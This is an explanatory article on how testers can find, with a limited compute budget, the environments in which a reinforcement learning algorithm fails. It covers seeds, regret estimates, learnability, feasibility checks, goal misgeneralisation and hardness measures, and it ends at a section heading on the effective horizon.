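# Finding in advance the environments in which a learning algorithm fails

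## The problem and why it looks circular

A learning algorithm may do well in most of the environments its developers care about and fail in a handful. Running it in every environment would reveal the failures, but each run takes time and computing power, and there are often thousands of environments. Testers therefore want to know in advance which environments to check.

The problem is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. An episode is one run from a starting situation to an end, and its return is the sum of its rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from observations, and a learning algorithm is the procedure that turns experience into a policy. The environment is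 everything the agent deals with, including the rules, the rewards and the starting situation.

### Families, policies and seeds

Environments usually come in families. An environment family is the set of environments that one program generates from different starting numbers, such as the thousands of mazes that a single maze-building program can produce. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) uses such families for curriculum learning, in which an agent trains in simple settings first and harder ones later. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) provides families for benchmarking. Its families consist of simulated robot tasks in which one main number sets the difficulty, such as the speed limit that a walking robot must obey.

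A family of environments is formally called a contextual Markov decision process. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines a context as an ID, a number or a list of parameters that determines which member of the family the agent faces and stays fixed for the whole episode. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a video game that generates a new level each time the player starts. Families differ in how much the context reveals. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) contrasts Minigrid, a grid world in which a list of parameters gives the position and appearance of every object, with Procgen, a suite of games whose levels can be selected only by an arbitrary number. Predicting failure from parameters requires a family like Minigrid, because an algorithm's failure on level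 4,071 of a Procgen game gives no information about how it will do on level 4,072.

The failure region is the part of the parameter space in which the system under test fails. In *RADIUM* (2024), a fixed robot control policy runs under environment parameters φ for a set number of steps, and φ counts as a failure if the resulting cost J reaches a threshold J*. The failure region can be very small. In a family of toy problems from *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent falls down a map at constant speed and can only shift left or right. From one stretch of starting points there is so much room that even clumsy steering works, while from another an obstacle blocks the way and no steering helps. The hard starts lie in a narrow strip where a disturbance pushes the agent to the right, and it survives only by getting to the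 left of the disturbance and then shifting left continuously. Because these starts are rare, the agent gets little practice at the different behavior they require.

Either a trained policy or the learning algorithm itself can fail in an environment, and testing the algorithm takes far more work. A trained policy is the fixed behaviour that a learning algorithm has produced. To test it, the tester runs it for some episodes without training it further. To test the learning algorithm, the tester has to train a new policy in the environment from scratch and see whether it learns. The two tests can give different results. For example, a policy trained in open mazes may get stuck in dense ones, even though the same algorithm would have learned to handle dense mazes if it had trained in them.

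Much of the work on searching for failures concerns fixed systems. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists the tasks as finding a disturbance that makes the system fail, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. In a typical set-up, described in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues), the tester picks a starting condition, runs one episode, and records a 1 for a catastrophe and a 0 otherwise. The result also depends on random factors that the tester can't see or control. An episode takes little computation compared with training, but *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* reports that random testing can take more computation in total than training did.

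Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which trains a policy largely on synthetic experience from a learned model of the environment, provides a good example of a failure of the algorithm itself. In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) examine a puzzling result from their own earlier work. MBPO consistently beat the simpler algorithm it builds on across six OpenAI Gym tasks, but on seven of fifteen DeepMind Control Suite tasks it ended no better than a random initial policy. Both suites use the same physics engine and pose similar problems of moving a simulated body, so a developer who had seen only the Gym results would have had little reason to expect the failures.

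Training also involves luck. The network's initial weights, the actions the agent happens to try and the random events in the environment vary between runs, and a number called the seed fixes them for each run. (Benchmarks such as Procgen also use "seed" for the number that selects a level, which is a parameter of the environment.) In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), ten runs of one algorithm on one task, with identical settings and different seeds, were split into two groups of five. A statistical test found that the groups' average learning curves came from different distributions (p = 0.0016). The number of seeds needed, which is the subject of *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), appears to depend on the family. In *CRAX*, the 95% confidence interval around the mean final score had a half-width of about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On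 two of the eight tasks, three runs happened to agree, but the next 17 contradicted them. By contrast, *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports seed variances of success between 0.001 and 0.006 on several maze and manipulation tasks, a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points. The agents in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) varied so little between seeds that the researchers used a single seed for their ablations, the experiments that remove one component at a time.

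### A thousand mazes and a hundred runs

Suppose a tester wants to know in which mazes a given learning algorithm fails when it trains there. The mazes vary in three parameters: wall density, distance from start to goal, and the amount of random noise in the reward. Each parameter has ten levels, which makes 1,000 mazes. One training run takes 2 GPU-hours (two hours on one graphics processor), so a full sweep with five seeds per maze would take 5,000 runs and 10,000 GPU-hours. The tester is limited to 100 runs, or 200 GPU-hours, which is 2% of the sweep.

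These compute requirements are not excessive. On one *CRAX* task, a training run of 500 million steps takes 13 minutes with one algorithm and 41 minutes with another, on a single H100 processor in a simulator built for speed. The confidence intervals reported by Tomilin and colleagues also narrow more slowly beyond about five seeds.

Now suppose the tester picks mazes at random. If the failure region takes up a share p of the family, one random maze misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent picks all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a region of 20 mazes, p is 2%. Twenty random mazes then miss it altogether with probability 0.98^20, or 67%. A hundred miss it with probability 0.98^100, or 13%. (The formula allows the same maze to come up twice. Picking 20 or 100 different mazes out of 1,000 brings the figures down slightly, to 66.5% and 12%.)

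So a tester who runs five seeds on each of 20 mazes will, two times out of three, miss a region where the algorithm reliably fails. Using the same 100 runs on 100 different mazes helps a great deal but still misses the region one time in eight. Finding no failures is therefore some way from a guarantee, which takes on the order of 1/p tests or more. The formula also counts a single hit as success, but 100 random mazes contain only two from the region on average, which is hardly enough to tell what the failing mazes have in common.

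### The circle, and three meanings of "before"

To do better than chance, the tester has to favour the mazes where the algorithm is likely to fail. This seems circular, because the tester has to run the algorithm to find out which mazes those are.

Designers of test environments have faced this circularity for some time. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) varies the physics of standard control tasks, such as the length and weight of a pole that the agent has to balance. It sets the parameter ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the default values would struggle in the wider range and fail at the extremes. Choosing those ranges requires already having some idea of where such a policy fails. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues point to a harder case in *Towards Flexible Task Environments for Comprehensive Evaluation of Artificial Intelligent Systems*. One method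 for generating variants of video games evaluates each candidate by simulating play, which is not feasible for very difficult games because it needs an agent already intelligent enough to play them.

The problem is less circular than it sounds, because establishing that the algorithm fails in a given maze takes a run, and probably several, but choosing that maze to test takes only a guess that beats chance. Suppose a rule of thumb, such as "dense walls and a distant goal", selects 200 of the 1,000 mazes, including 16 of the 20 in which the algorithm fails. The algorithm then fails in 8% of the shortlisted mazes, and 20 random picks from the shortlist have a 19% chance (0.92^20) of missing every failure, compared with 67% for 20 picks from the whole family. The rule is therefore useful even though it is wrong about 184 of the 200 mazes it selects. However, it leaves out four failing mazes,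 which a tester who runs only shortlisted mazes will never find. Some runs have to go to mazes outside the shortlist to reveal the failures that the rule misses.

What such a guess can draw on depends on how one reads "before evaluation", a phrase that covers at least three situations.

On the strictest reading, "in advance" means before any learning algorithm has trained in any member of the family. The tester still has the program that generates the environments and knows how the algorithm works. For a maze, one can compute the shortest path to the goal, count the dead ends and compare the noise in the reward with its size. Thórisson and colleagues wanted environments whose parameters have predictable effects largely for this purpose, though they warned that a small change in the code can have a large effect, which complicates any analysis of structure alone. Such evidence is useful only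 if failures follow from structure. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil argue that collapses like MBPO's "are rarely random", and they call for a taxonomy that links properties of environments to the assumptions of algorithms, so that practitioners can anticipate trouble. They cite one link that practitioners already use, which is that the algorithm TD3 does well when rewards are frequent and fails when they are sparse, unless it is combined with a second technique. These two explained cases fall well short of a taxonomy, and MBPO's failure was explained only after it happened.

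More loosely, "in advance" can mean before this particular algorithm has run. Other systems may already have run, such as last year's version, a smaller network, an algorithm that needs less compute, or the same agent earlier in training. Their failures are evidence about the new system to the extent that the systems fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues state that such a relationship is the key assumption of their method, which uses less robust agents to learn where the final agent is likely to fail. In the maze family, the tester might train a small network for a few minutes in each of several hundred mazes and look at where it does worst. This evidence will not reveal a weakness that only the new algorithm has.

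The loosest reading of "in advance", and perhaps the most common in practice, is before the full evaluation has run. The tester already has some results for the algorithm and uses them to choose the next runs. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) does this by fitting a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the outcome of a run from its parameters, and refitting it as results come in. The circularity is then manageable, because a few runs give a rough estimate of where the algorithm fails, and the tester can use that estimate to choose further runs that correct it. But the first runs must be chosen without any results, and if 20 random mazes all miss the failure region, the surrogate has no failure to learn from. Evidence from structure or from other systems is useful at this stage, and a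 tester can combine it with the results of the runs.

### More mazes or more seeds

However the tester chooses the mazes, 100 training runs can cover 100 mazes with one seed each, 20 mazes with five seeds each, or something in between. Suppose that 60% of runs fail in each of the 20 bad mazes, and that bad luck alone makes 5% of runs fail in each of the others. With m random mazes and k seeds in each, the chance that no run fails in a bad maze is (1 − p[1 − (1 − q)^k])^m, where p is the share of mazes that are bad and q is the share of runs that fail in a bad maze, here 60%.

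| Use of 100 runs | Chance of no failed run from a bad maze, if all runs there fail | The same, if 60% fail | Standard error of the average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mazes, 1 seed | 13% | 30% | 2.4 points |
| 50 mazes, 2 seeds | 36% | 43% | 2.5 points |
| 20 mazes, 5 seeds | 67% | 67% | 2.8 points |

Spreading the runs across different mazes is at least as likely to catch a failure as repeating them in one maze, whatever the value of q. A second seed in the same maze helps only if that maze is bad and the first run succeeded.

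The last column follows from a formula that *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues, 2026) derives for robots opening the doors and drawers of randomly arranged shelves. With K arrangements and J attempts at each task, the variance of the average success rate is (σ² + B/J)/K, where σ² measures how much the arrangements differ in difficulty and B measures chance variation within an arrangement. More attempts shrink only the B/J term, so repetition alone cannot bring the variance below σ²/K. When K is small, robots tested on different arrangements can be ranked wrongly. On identical shelves, one robot opened drawers in 92.7% of attempts and the other in 58.1%, but the better robot scored 65.0% on one small random subset of the shelves and the worse robot scored 70.7% on another.

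The 20 bad mazes lower the maze family's overall success rate from 95% to 93.9%. That drop is less than half a standard error under every design in the table, so a tester who reports only the average will not notice them.

Extra seeds are worth running in a maze once a run there has failed. With one seed in each of 100 mazes, the tester can expect about one failed run from a bad maze and about five from healthy ones, but can't tell which is which. Five seeds per maze separate the two well, since three or more fail 68% of the time in a bad maze and about 0.1% of the time in a healthy one. This suggests testing in two stages. The tester first runs one seed in each of 80 mazes, which produces about five failures on average, then uses the remaining 20 runs to try four more seeds in each of those five mazes. The first stage has a 38% chance of missing the region, compared with 30% for 100 mazes,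 but the second stage lets the tester tell which failures came from bad mazes.

*JustRUA* (2026), a study of language models that operate robots, similarly saves runs on a set of 42 tasks. It runs the 23 tasks with the most variable scores on four layouts each and the other 19 on one. The resulting 111 episodes give a steadier overall score than running every task three times, which takes 126. The selection relied on eight rounds of results from the default set-up, so the method saves runs only after those rounds are complete. Using fewer environments may also save nothing if each then needs more seeds. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tried choosing an algorithm's settings on four environments instead of six, but the extra seeds this required cancelled the saving.

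All these figures depend on treating each run as either failed or not, and on counting a maze with three failed runs out of five as bad. The tester has to make both decisions before the first run.

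## Deciding what counts as a failure

An automatic search for failing environments ranks them by some number, and which ones it finds depends on that number. For example, if a maze program sometimes walls in the goal completely, a search for the maze in which an agent scores lowest will return one of those mazes. Every agent scores zero there, so the result exposes a fault in the maze program and gives no information about the agent.

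Testers have four main criteria to choose from. The simplest is a return threshold, which counts any environment with a return below some cut-off as a failure. (For a language-model agent, a program that checks the finished task usually does this job.) A search for the lowest return needs no cut-off and ranks environments from worst to best. Regret is the best achievable return in an environment minus the return that the agent achieved there. Since the best achievable return is usually unknown, testers often fall back on return relative to a reference agent, meaning some other agent that has attempted the same environments. (For a learning algorithm, "regret" can also mean the reward lost over the whole of training, which is a different quantity.)

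Three mazes show how much the results of these criteria can differ. An agent earns a return of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so its average return equals its success rate. In the sealed maze, walls enclose the goal. In the long maze, the reference agent usually completes the winding route to the goal, but the tested agent usually doesn't. In the windy maze, random gusts blow both agents off course, and both do poorly.

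| Maze | Reference agent succeeds | Tested agent succeeds | Gap to the reference | Possible range of true regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0 |
| Long | 90% | 10% | 80 points | 80 to 90 points |
| Windy | 8% | 5% | 3 points | 3 to 95 points |

A threshold of 50% flags all three mazes. Minimising return picks the sealed maze. Maximising regret, with the reference agent used in place of the best possible agent, picks the long maze. This is the only maze where the tester has evidence that the tested agent should have done much better.

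An agent that scores close to the reference agent may still be far from the best possible score. The windy maze is a possible example. If no policy can reliably get through the gusts, the agent's true regret there is about 3 points. If some untried policy could always get through, it is 95 points, more than in the long maze.

### Estimating regret with two agents

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimated regret by training the reference agent alongside the agent under test. In unsupervised environment design, a program chooses the environments that the agent trains in. Their method, PAIRED, uses three networks: an adversary that builds mazes, a protagonist that the developer wants to train, and an antagonist that serves as the reference agent.

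1. The adversary places the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a grid of 13 by 13 squares.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in that maze.
3. The program subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return. If the antagonist scores 0, 0.7, 0 and 0.8 and the protagonist scores 0, 0, 0.4 and 0, the estimated regret is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. All three networks update, and the adversary builds another maze.

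In a sealed maze, the protagonist and antagonist both score 0, so the difference between their returns is 0 and the adversary gains nothing by building such a maze. When Dennis and colleagues removed the antagonist and rewarded the adversary for low returns instead, it had an incentive to build mazes with unreachable goals. Agents trained on PAIRED's mazes solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of trials and a hand-designed maze in 18%. Agents trained against the low-return adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

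Luck can inflate this estimate of regret because it compares a best score with an average. Suppose the goal is behind one of two identical doors, the program picks the door at random every episode, and the agent may open only one. No policy can succeed more than half the time, so the true regret is zero. Yet the antagonist's best score in four episodes is 1 with probability 15/16, so the estimated regret averages 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44. Dennis and colleagues chose the maximum because it reduced noise in training, but a tester is better off comparing two averages.

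The accuracy of the estimate also depends on how well the antagonist performs. If the two agents and the adversary reach equilibrium, where none can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. This guarantee is useless in environments where the antagonist has learned nothing. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* raises the same objection and adds that training a good antagonist takes a lot of computation, so with a fixed amount of computation, better estimates mean fewer environments.

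If a tester with 100 training runs also trains a reference algorithm in every maze, the runs cover only 50 mazes, and the chance of picking none of the 20 bad ones rises from 13% to 36%. An algorithm that succeeds in a maze has little regret there, so the tester needs to train the reference only in mazes where the tested algorithm failed. At the earlier failure rates (60% in bad mazes, 5% elsewhere), testing 94 mazes produces about six failures, and the remaining six runs can be used to train the reference in those mazes.

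How the environment scales its rewards also matters. Dennis and colleagues prove that minimising the worst regret yields a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, under two conditions. Some such policy must exist, and the gap between the lowest successful return and the highest failing return must exceed the spread of returns within each group. A tester can therefore use this gap as a cut-off for regret. Failing where success was possible gives regret at least as large as the gap, while succeeding inefficiently, or failing where nobody could succeed, gives less.

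The standard reward in these mazes violates the condition. An agent that reaches the goal after a fraction f of the allowed time gets 1 − 0.9f, so successes score between 0.1 and 1 and failures score 0. If the agent takes 90% of the time in a maze that a good policy solves in 10%, its regret is 0.91 − 0.19 = 0.72. If it fails in a maze that takes even the best policy 80% of the time, its regret is only 0.28. A search for high regret under this reward would therefore rank the slow success above the failure. Scoring each episode as 1 for success or 0 for failure before computing regret avoids the problem.

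### Regret that no policy can remove

Some regret comes from information the agent lacks. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, one with the goal on the left and one with the goal on the right. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong turn −1. An agent that turns at random averages 0 in each maze, while a policy that knew which maze it was in would score 1. The regret is therefore 1 in both, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. Ordinary mazes in the same family give a reward of at most 0.9, so even an agent that fails all of them has a regret of at most 0.9 in each. An adversary that maximises regret will therefore keep choosing the T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and a tester's search for high regret would return them too.

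The refinement solves the problem in stages. It first finds a policy that minimises the worst regret, then freezes that policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the environments the adversary chose. It removes those environments, minimises the worst regret over the rest, and repeats the process until none are left. Each stage keeps the earlier guarantee and can only improve the worst case among the remaining environments.

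In one experiment, the agent must pull the right lever out of 64, and an adversary decides whether to reveal the answer. Rewards are ten times larger when the answer is hidden. Guessing then earns about −9.7 on average, when the best possible is 10, so the regret is nearly 20. When the answer is visible, the regret is at most 2. Under standard regret-based training, the adversary hid the answer almost every time, and the agents failed even when they could see the right lever. Agents trained with the staged method did equally well at guessing and solved every visible case.

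Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to contain a lot of unavoidable regret, and acknowledge that such regret had not caused major problems in many earlier benchmarks. Their method also requires knowing which observations can arise in which environments. A tester can get much of the benefit more simply by using a reference agent that sees only what the tested agent sees. In the T-mazes, that reference agent also averages 0, so the gap between the two agents' scores disappears.

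### Separating infeasible environments from agent errors

In a maze, a shortest-path search shows whether a route to the goal exists. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to other simulated tasks. Its tool, AIProbe, generates varied environments by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into equal intervals and samples from every interval. A search program then looks for a sequence of actions that completes the task. It can take the same actions as the agent, but it tries them in the simulator to find their effects instead of using the agent's model of the world. AIProbe records an agent error if the search finds a safe plan and the agent fails, and an environment error if the search finds no safe plan.

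Separating infeasible tasks from agent errors can change how an agent is judged. In a grid world where the agent must avoid lava, about 6,815 of 10,000 generated tasks were infeasible, and the standard agent made no errors in the other 3,185. Counting every failure would have attributed thousands of errors to it. An agent that could not sense lava failed in about 2,138 of the feasible tasks. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, most failures were agent errors, with about 25 infeasible tasks and 263 errors.

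Finding a plan that works in a deterministic simulator proves that the task is feasible, but a failed search proves that it is infeasible only if the search covered every possible plan. Mehta and colleagues allowed an hour and a half per task, and in the game Flappy Bird they classified only about 2,300 of 10,000 tasks as feasible or infeasible. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* instead trains a classifier to predict which parameters are feasible.

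Feasibility is also a weak standard. A planner that can retry actions in a simulator may solve both T-mazes, even though no agent could reliably solve both from what it sees. And when we test a learning algorithm, knowing that a route exists doesn't tell us whether any algorithm could learn it from the available experience. The only way to show that is to find another algorithm that does learn it.

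### Why cheap estimates of regret go wrong

Many training methods avoid the cost of a second agent by estimating regret from the agent's own records. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, examined the two most common estimates. Both use the value function V, which is the agent's running prediction of the return it will get:

- Positive value loss = (1/T) Σ max(Aₜ, 0)
- Maximum Monte Carlo = (1/T) Σ (Rmax − V(oₜ))

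The sums run over the T steps of an episode, and oₜ is the observation at step t. Aₜ measures how much better the rest of the episode went than the agent predicted. It adds up the prediction errors δₖ = Rₖ + γV(oₖ₊₁) − V(oₖ) from step t onward, each weighted by (γλ)^(k−t). Here Rₖ is the reward at step k, γ discounts later rewards, and λ gives distant errors less weight. Rmax is the highest return the agent has obtained in that environment.

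Neither formula includes the best achievable return. If an agent has never solved a maze, Rmax is 0, and maximum Monte Carlo gives the maze a score near 0 whether or not it can be solved. If an agent always earns 1 but predicts 0.6, the maze scores 0.4, although the true regret is zero. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) points out that positive value loss favours situations where the agent did better than expected, even though the goal is to find failures.

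To test the estimates, Rutherford and colleagues built JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot steers around obstacles using laser range readings. They collected 2,500 environments spread evenly across ten bands of success rate and compared each estimate with the agent's actual results. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate, whereas a measure of failure should fall. Positive value loss was weakly related to how much the agent could still learn, but it was so noisy that it was also high in environments the agent had mastered. The researchers suspect that the value function is inaccurate because the robot sees so little of the map.

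The effect on training was large. Prioritised level replay trains agents on stored high-scoring environments, and ACCEL also edits these to make new ones. With either estimate, the agents already succeeded in 84% to 97% of attempts in the stored environments on average. *TRACED* (2025) tries to correct positive value loss by adding the error of a model that predicts what happens next. It proves that the worst-case bound on the estimation error is tighter if the added term has the right weight, though part of the error remains.

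Rutherford and colleagues replaced regret with learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in an environment. Here p can be read as the chance of a useful success and 1 − p as the room for improvement. The score is also the variance of a single pass-or-fail attempt, and it peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Their method, Sampling for Learnability, periodically runs the current agent in thousands of random environments and trains it on those with the highest scores. The selected environments averaged a learnability of 0.22, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for those the older methods stored.

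The comparison covered JaxNav with one robot, JaxNav with four, the grid mazes of Minigrid, and XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and goals also vary. Sampling for Learnability produced the most robust agents of the practical methods in all four. On single-robot JaxNav, the only method that matched it used privileged information to draw only solvable environments and scored them by 1 − p, which comes close to true regret. When that method could also draw unsolvable environments, it did poorly because they dominated the selection. So regret itself worked well as a score, and the problem was in the estimates of it.

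Learnability is a rule for choosing training environments, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has since used it that way. Learnability is a poor criterion for failure because a solvable maze in which the agent always fails scores zero, the same as a sealed one. The long maze scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while a maze that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25. The score also requires every attempt to either succeed or fail, and Rutherford and colleagues tested it only in environments with deterministic rules.

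### The worst α% of a family

Rutherford and colleagues also proposed a way to score an agent on a whole family of environments. They draw 10,000 random solvable environments, run ten episodes in each, and take the α% with the lowest success rates. They then run the agent again in those environments and report its average success. A similar measure in finance, conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst cases.

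Suppose an agent's success rates in ten environments are 100, 100, 100, 90, 90, 80, 70, 50, 20 and 0%. Its average is 70% over all ten environments, 44% over the worst 50% of them ((80 + 70 + 50 + 20 + 0)/5), 23.3% over the worst 30%, and 0% over the worst 10%. If the agent runs again in the three worst environments and scores 60, 20 and 10%, the reported figure for α = 30 is the average of these new scores, 30%.

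The second set of runs matters because the lowest scores are partly bad luck. If an agent's true success rate were 90% in each of 10,000 environments and it ran ten episodes in each, about 128 environments would show six or fewer successes by chance, and the worst 1% would average about 58%. If the agent ran again in those worst environments, it would average about 90%.

The maze family averages 93.9% overall despite its 20 bad mazes, but the worst 10% of mazes average 84% and the worst 2% average 40%. The measure therefore reveals the failure region only if α is small enough to match the region's size. Computing it also takes at least 100,000 episodes at the scale Rutherford and colleagues used, which is practical for a trained policy in a fast simulator but not when every test is a training run.

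### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A high return doesn't show that an agent has learned what its designer intended. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 980 of 1,000 mazes. An agent that has learned to go to the corner succeeds in about 98% of the mazes overall. It gets the full reward in those 980, so no return threshold will flag any of them. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal that happened to fit the training environments.

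Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call an environment "distinguishing" if a policy that is optimal for the substitute goal can fall well short on the true one. They prove that training for the highest average return can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal if distinguishing environments are rare enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training environments are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the substitute goal and loses return only in those environments loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may well produce it. In theory, minimising the worst regret prevents this, because an adversary choosing the environments would concentrate on the distinguishing ones.

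The researchers tested this in three grid worlds. In one the substitute goal was the corner, in another it was a dish that usually held the cheese, and in the third the agent had to collect keys and open chests with them. Most training mazes in the third world had three keys and ten chests, which rewards collecting every key. The test mazes had ten keys and three chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines, then tested the agents only on distinguishing mazes. Some of these mazes were unsolvable, so they used the return of agents trained entirely on distinguishing mazes as the highest return to expect.

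Agents trained on random mazes pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing mazes made up about 10% of training in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. Regret-based training did better in most cases. In the corner world, every regret-based method learned the right goal with 1% distinguishing mazes. When it had the exact best return for each maze, ACCEL learned the right goal in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing mazes above zero.

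The results were worse when ACCEL had to estimate the best return from the highest score so far. In the key world, it did worse than training on random mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the distinguishing mazes having few chests, which makes an agent unlikely to stumble on a high score. The estimated best return is then too low, so mazes in which the agent is failing appear to have little regret.

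A tester can record two returns in each run, one for the true goal and one for a suspected substitute. A low score on both suggests that the agent lacks the skill, while a low score on the true goal and a high one on the substitute suggests that it has learned the wrong goal. Agents trained on random mazes showed the second pattern. The comparison is informative only in mazes where the two goals call for different behavior. A tester who suspects that the agent is heading for the corner instead of the cheese can identify these mazes before running the agent, by checking where the cheese is.

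## Predicting failure from the structure of the environment

A tester who has the program that generates the mazes can calculate how hard each one should be before any agent trains in it. Most of these calculations, called hardness measures, predict the failures of neural-network agents poorly. One measure, the effective horizon, predicted failures fairly well in a large test, but computing it exactly requires a complete table of the environment, and it doesn't depend on what the agent sees.

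These calculations treat the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action in each state. The probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the agent got there. In a maze, the state is the agent's cell and the direction it faces. If the number of states is finite, a program can list them all in a table and work out the best policy exactly. V*(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s onward, and Q*(s, a) is the highest expected return from s if the agent first takes action a.

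### Distances, gaps and bad policies

*Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (Conserva and Rauber, 2022) divides hardness into visitation complexity, the difficulty of reaching all the states, and estimation complexity, the difficulty of working out a good policy from the experience collected in them.

The diameter measures visitation complexity. It is the largest expected number of steps, over all pairs of states, that the fastest policy takes to get from the first state to the second. A corridor of 50 cells has a diameter of 49 steps if the agent can step either way. If half of all moves fail and leave the agent where it was, the diameter doubles to 98. The diameter doesn't depend on rewards, so it is the same whether the goal is next to the start or at the far end.

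Suboptimality gaps measure part of the estimation complexity. The gap Δ(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a) is the return lost by taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. With the standard maze reward of 1 − 0.9f used earlier and a limit of 100 steps, a step in the wrong direction and the step back waste 2% of the available steps, so the gap is 0.018. If the reward also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, an agent that otherwise acts optimally has to try each action about 60 times before the gap is as large as the standard error of its estimate. With a standard deviation of 1, it has to try each action about 6,000 times.

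The gap is 0.018 in both cases. Conserva and Rauber point out that almost no measure based on values depends on how noisy the rewards are. In the family of 1,000 mazes, the gaps and the diameter therefore do not change across the ten levels of reward noise, even if noise is what makes the algorithm fail.

Theorists reduce an environment's difficulty to a single number by summing 1/Δ, the reciprocal of the gap, over all suboptimal actions. Very small gaps dominate this sum, although choosing an action with a very small gap hardly lowers the return. An environment can therefore score as very hard even though a nearly optimal policy is easy to find.

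Conserva and Rauber tested these measures in empty grid worlds with their software package, Colosseum. They compared each measure with the total reward that a well-tuned algorithm lost during training. When random actions replaced the agent's choices more often, the diameter rose much faster than the lost reward. The random actions made deliberate movement harder, but they also made the agent's choices matter less. When the grid was enlarged, the diameter rose roughly in proportion to the number of states, while the lost reward rose faster.

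*Bad-Policy Density* (Abel, Allen and colleagues, 2021) proposes measuring an environment's difficulty by the share of deterministic policies whose return from the start is no higher than some threshold τ. (A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state.) This measure doesn't separate the sources of difficulty. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient for all large environments. A tester can estimate it by sampling policies, but the estimate is least informative in the hardest environments. If one policy in a million has a return above τ, a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing none, and the tester then can't tell this environment from one where only one policy in a billion has a return that high.

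### An environment built to defeat every algorithm

Researchers can also use theory to construct a hard case directly. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) describe an environment with A actions and episodes of T steps, in which one sequence of T actions earns 1, every other sequence earns 0, and the agent gets no hint along the way. With four actions and ten steps, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible sequences.

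There are 1,048,576 environments that differ only in which sequence is rewarded. An algorithm receives the same zeros in all of them until it hits the rewarded sequence, so it has no basis for behaving differently before then. Each unsuccessful episode rules out just one environment. To have an even chance of success in every environment, the algorithm must try about half of the sequences, which takes at least T(⌈A^T/2⌉ − 1) steps, or about 5.2 million here. Trying the sequences in random order takes T⌈A^T/2⌉ steps, only one episode more, so no method can do much better.

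A tester can also use this argument to construct an environment in which the algorithm fails. The tester runs the algorithm once with the reward always at zero, records the sequences it tries within its budget, and attaches the reward to one it never tried. If the algorithm runs again with the same seed and budget, it will never receive the reward.

Within such a family, the sequence length also predicts how likely random exploration is to fail. An agent that acts at random for 5 million steps is almost certain to find the rewarded sequence if it is eight actions long. The chance falls to 38% for ten actions and 0.03% for fifteen.

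Most environments provide more hints than this one, so the worst-case formula greatly overestimates the number of steps needed to solve them. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, the formula gives about 10^25 steps. Both algorithms that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on it solved it in fewer than 1.5 million.

### The effective horizon

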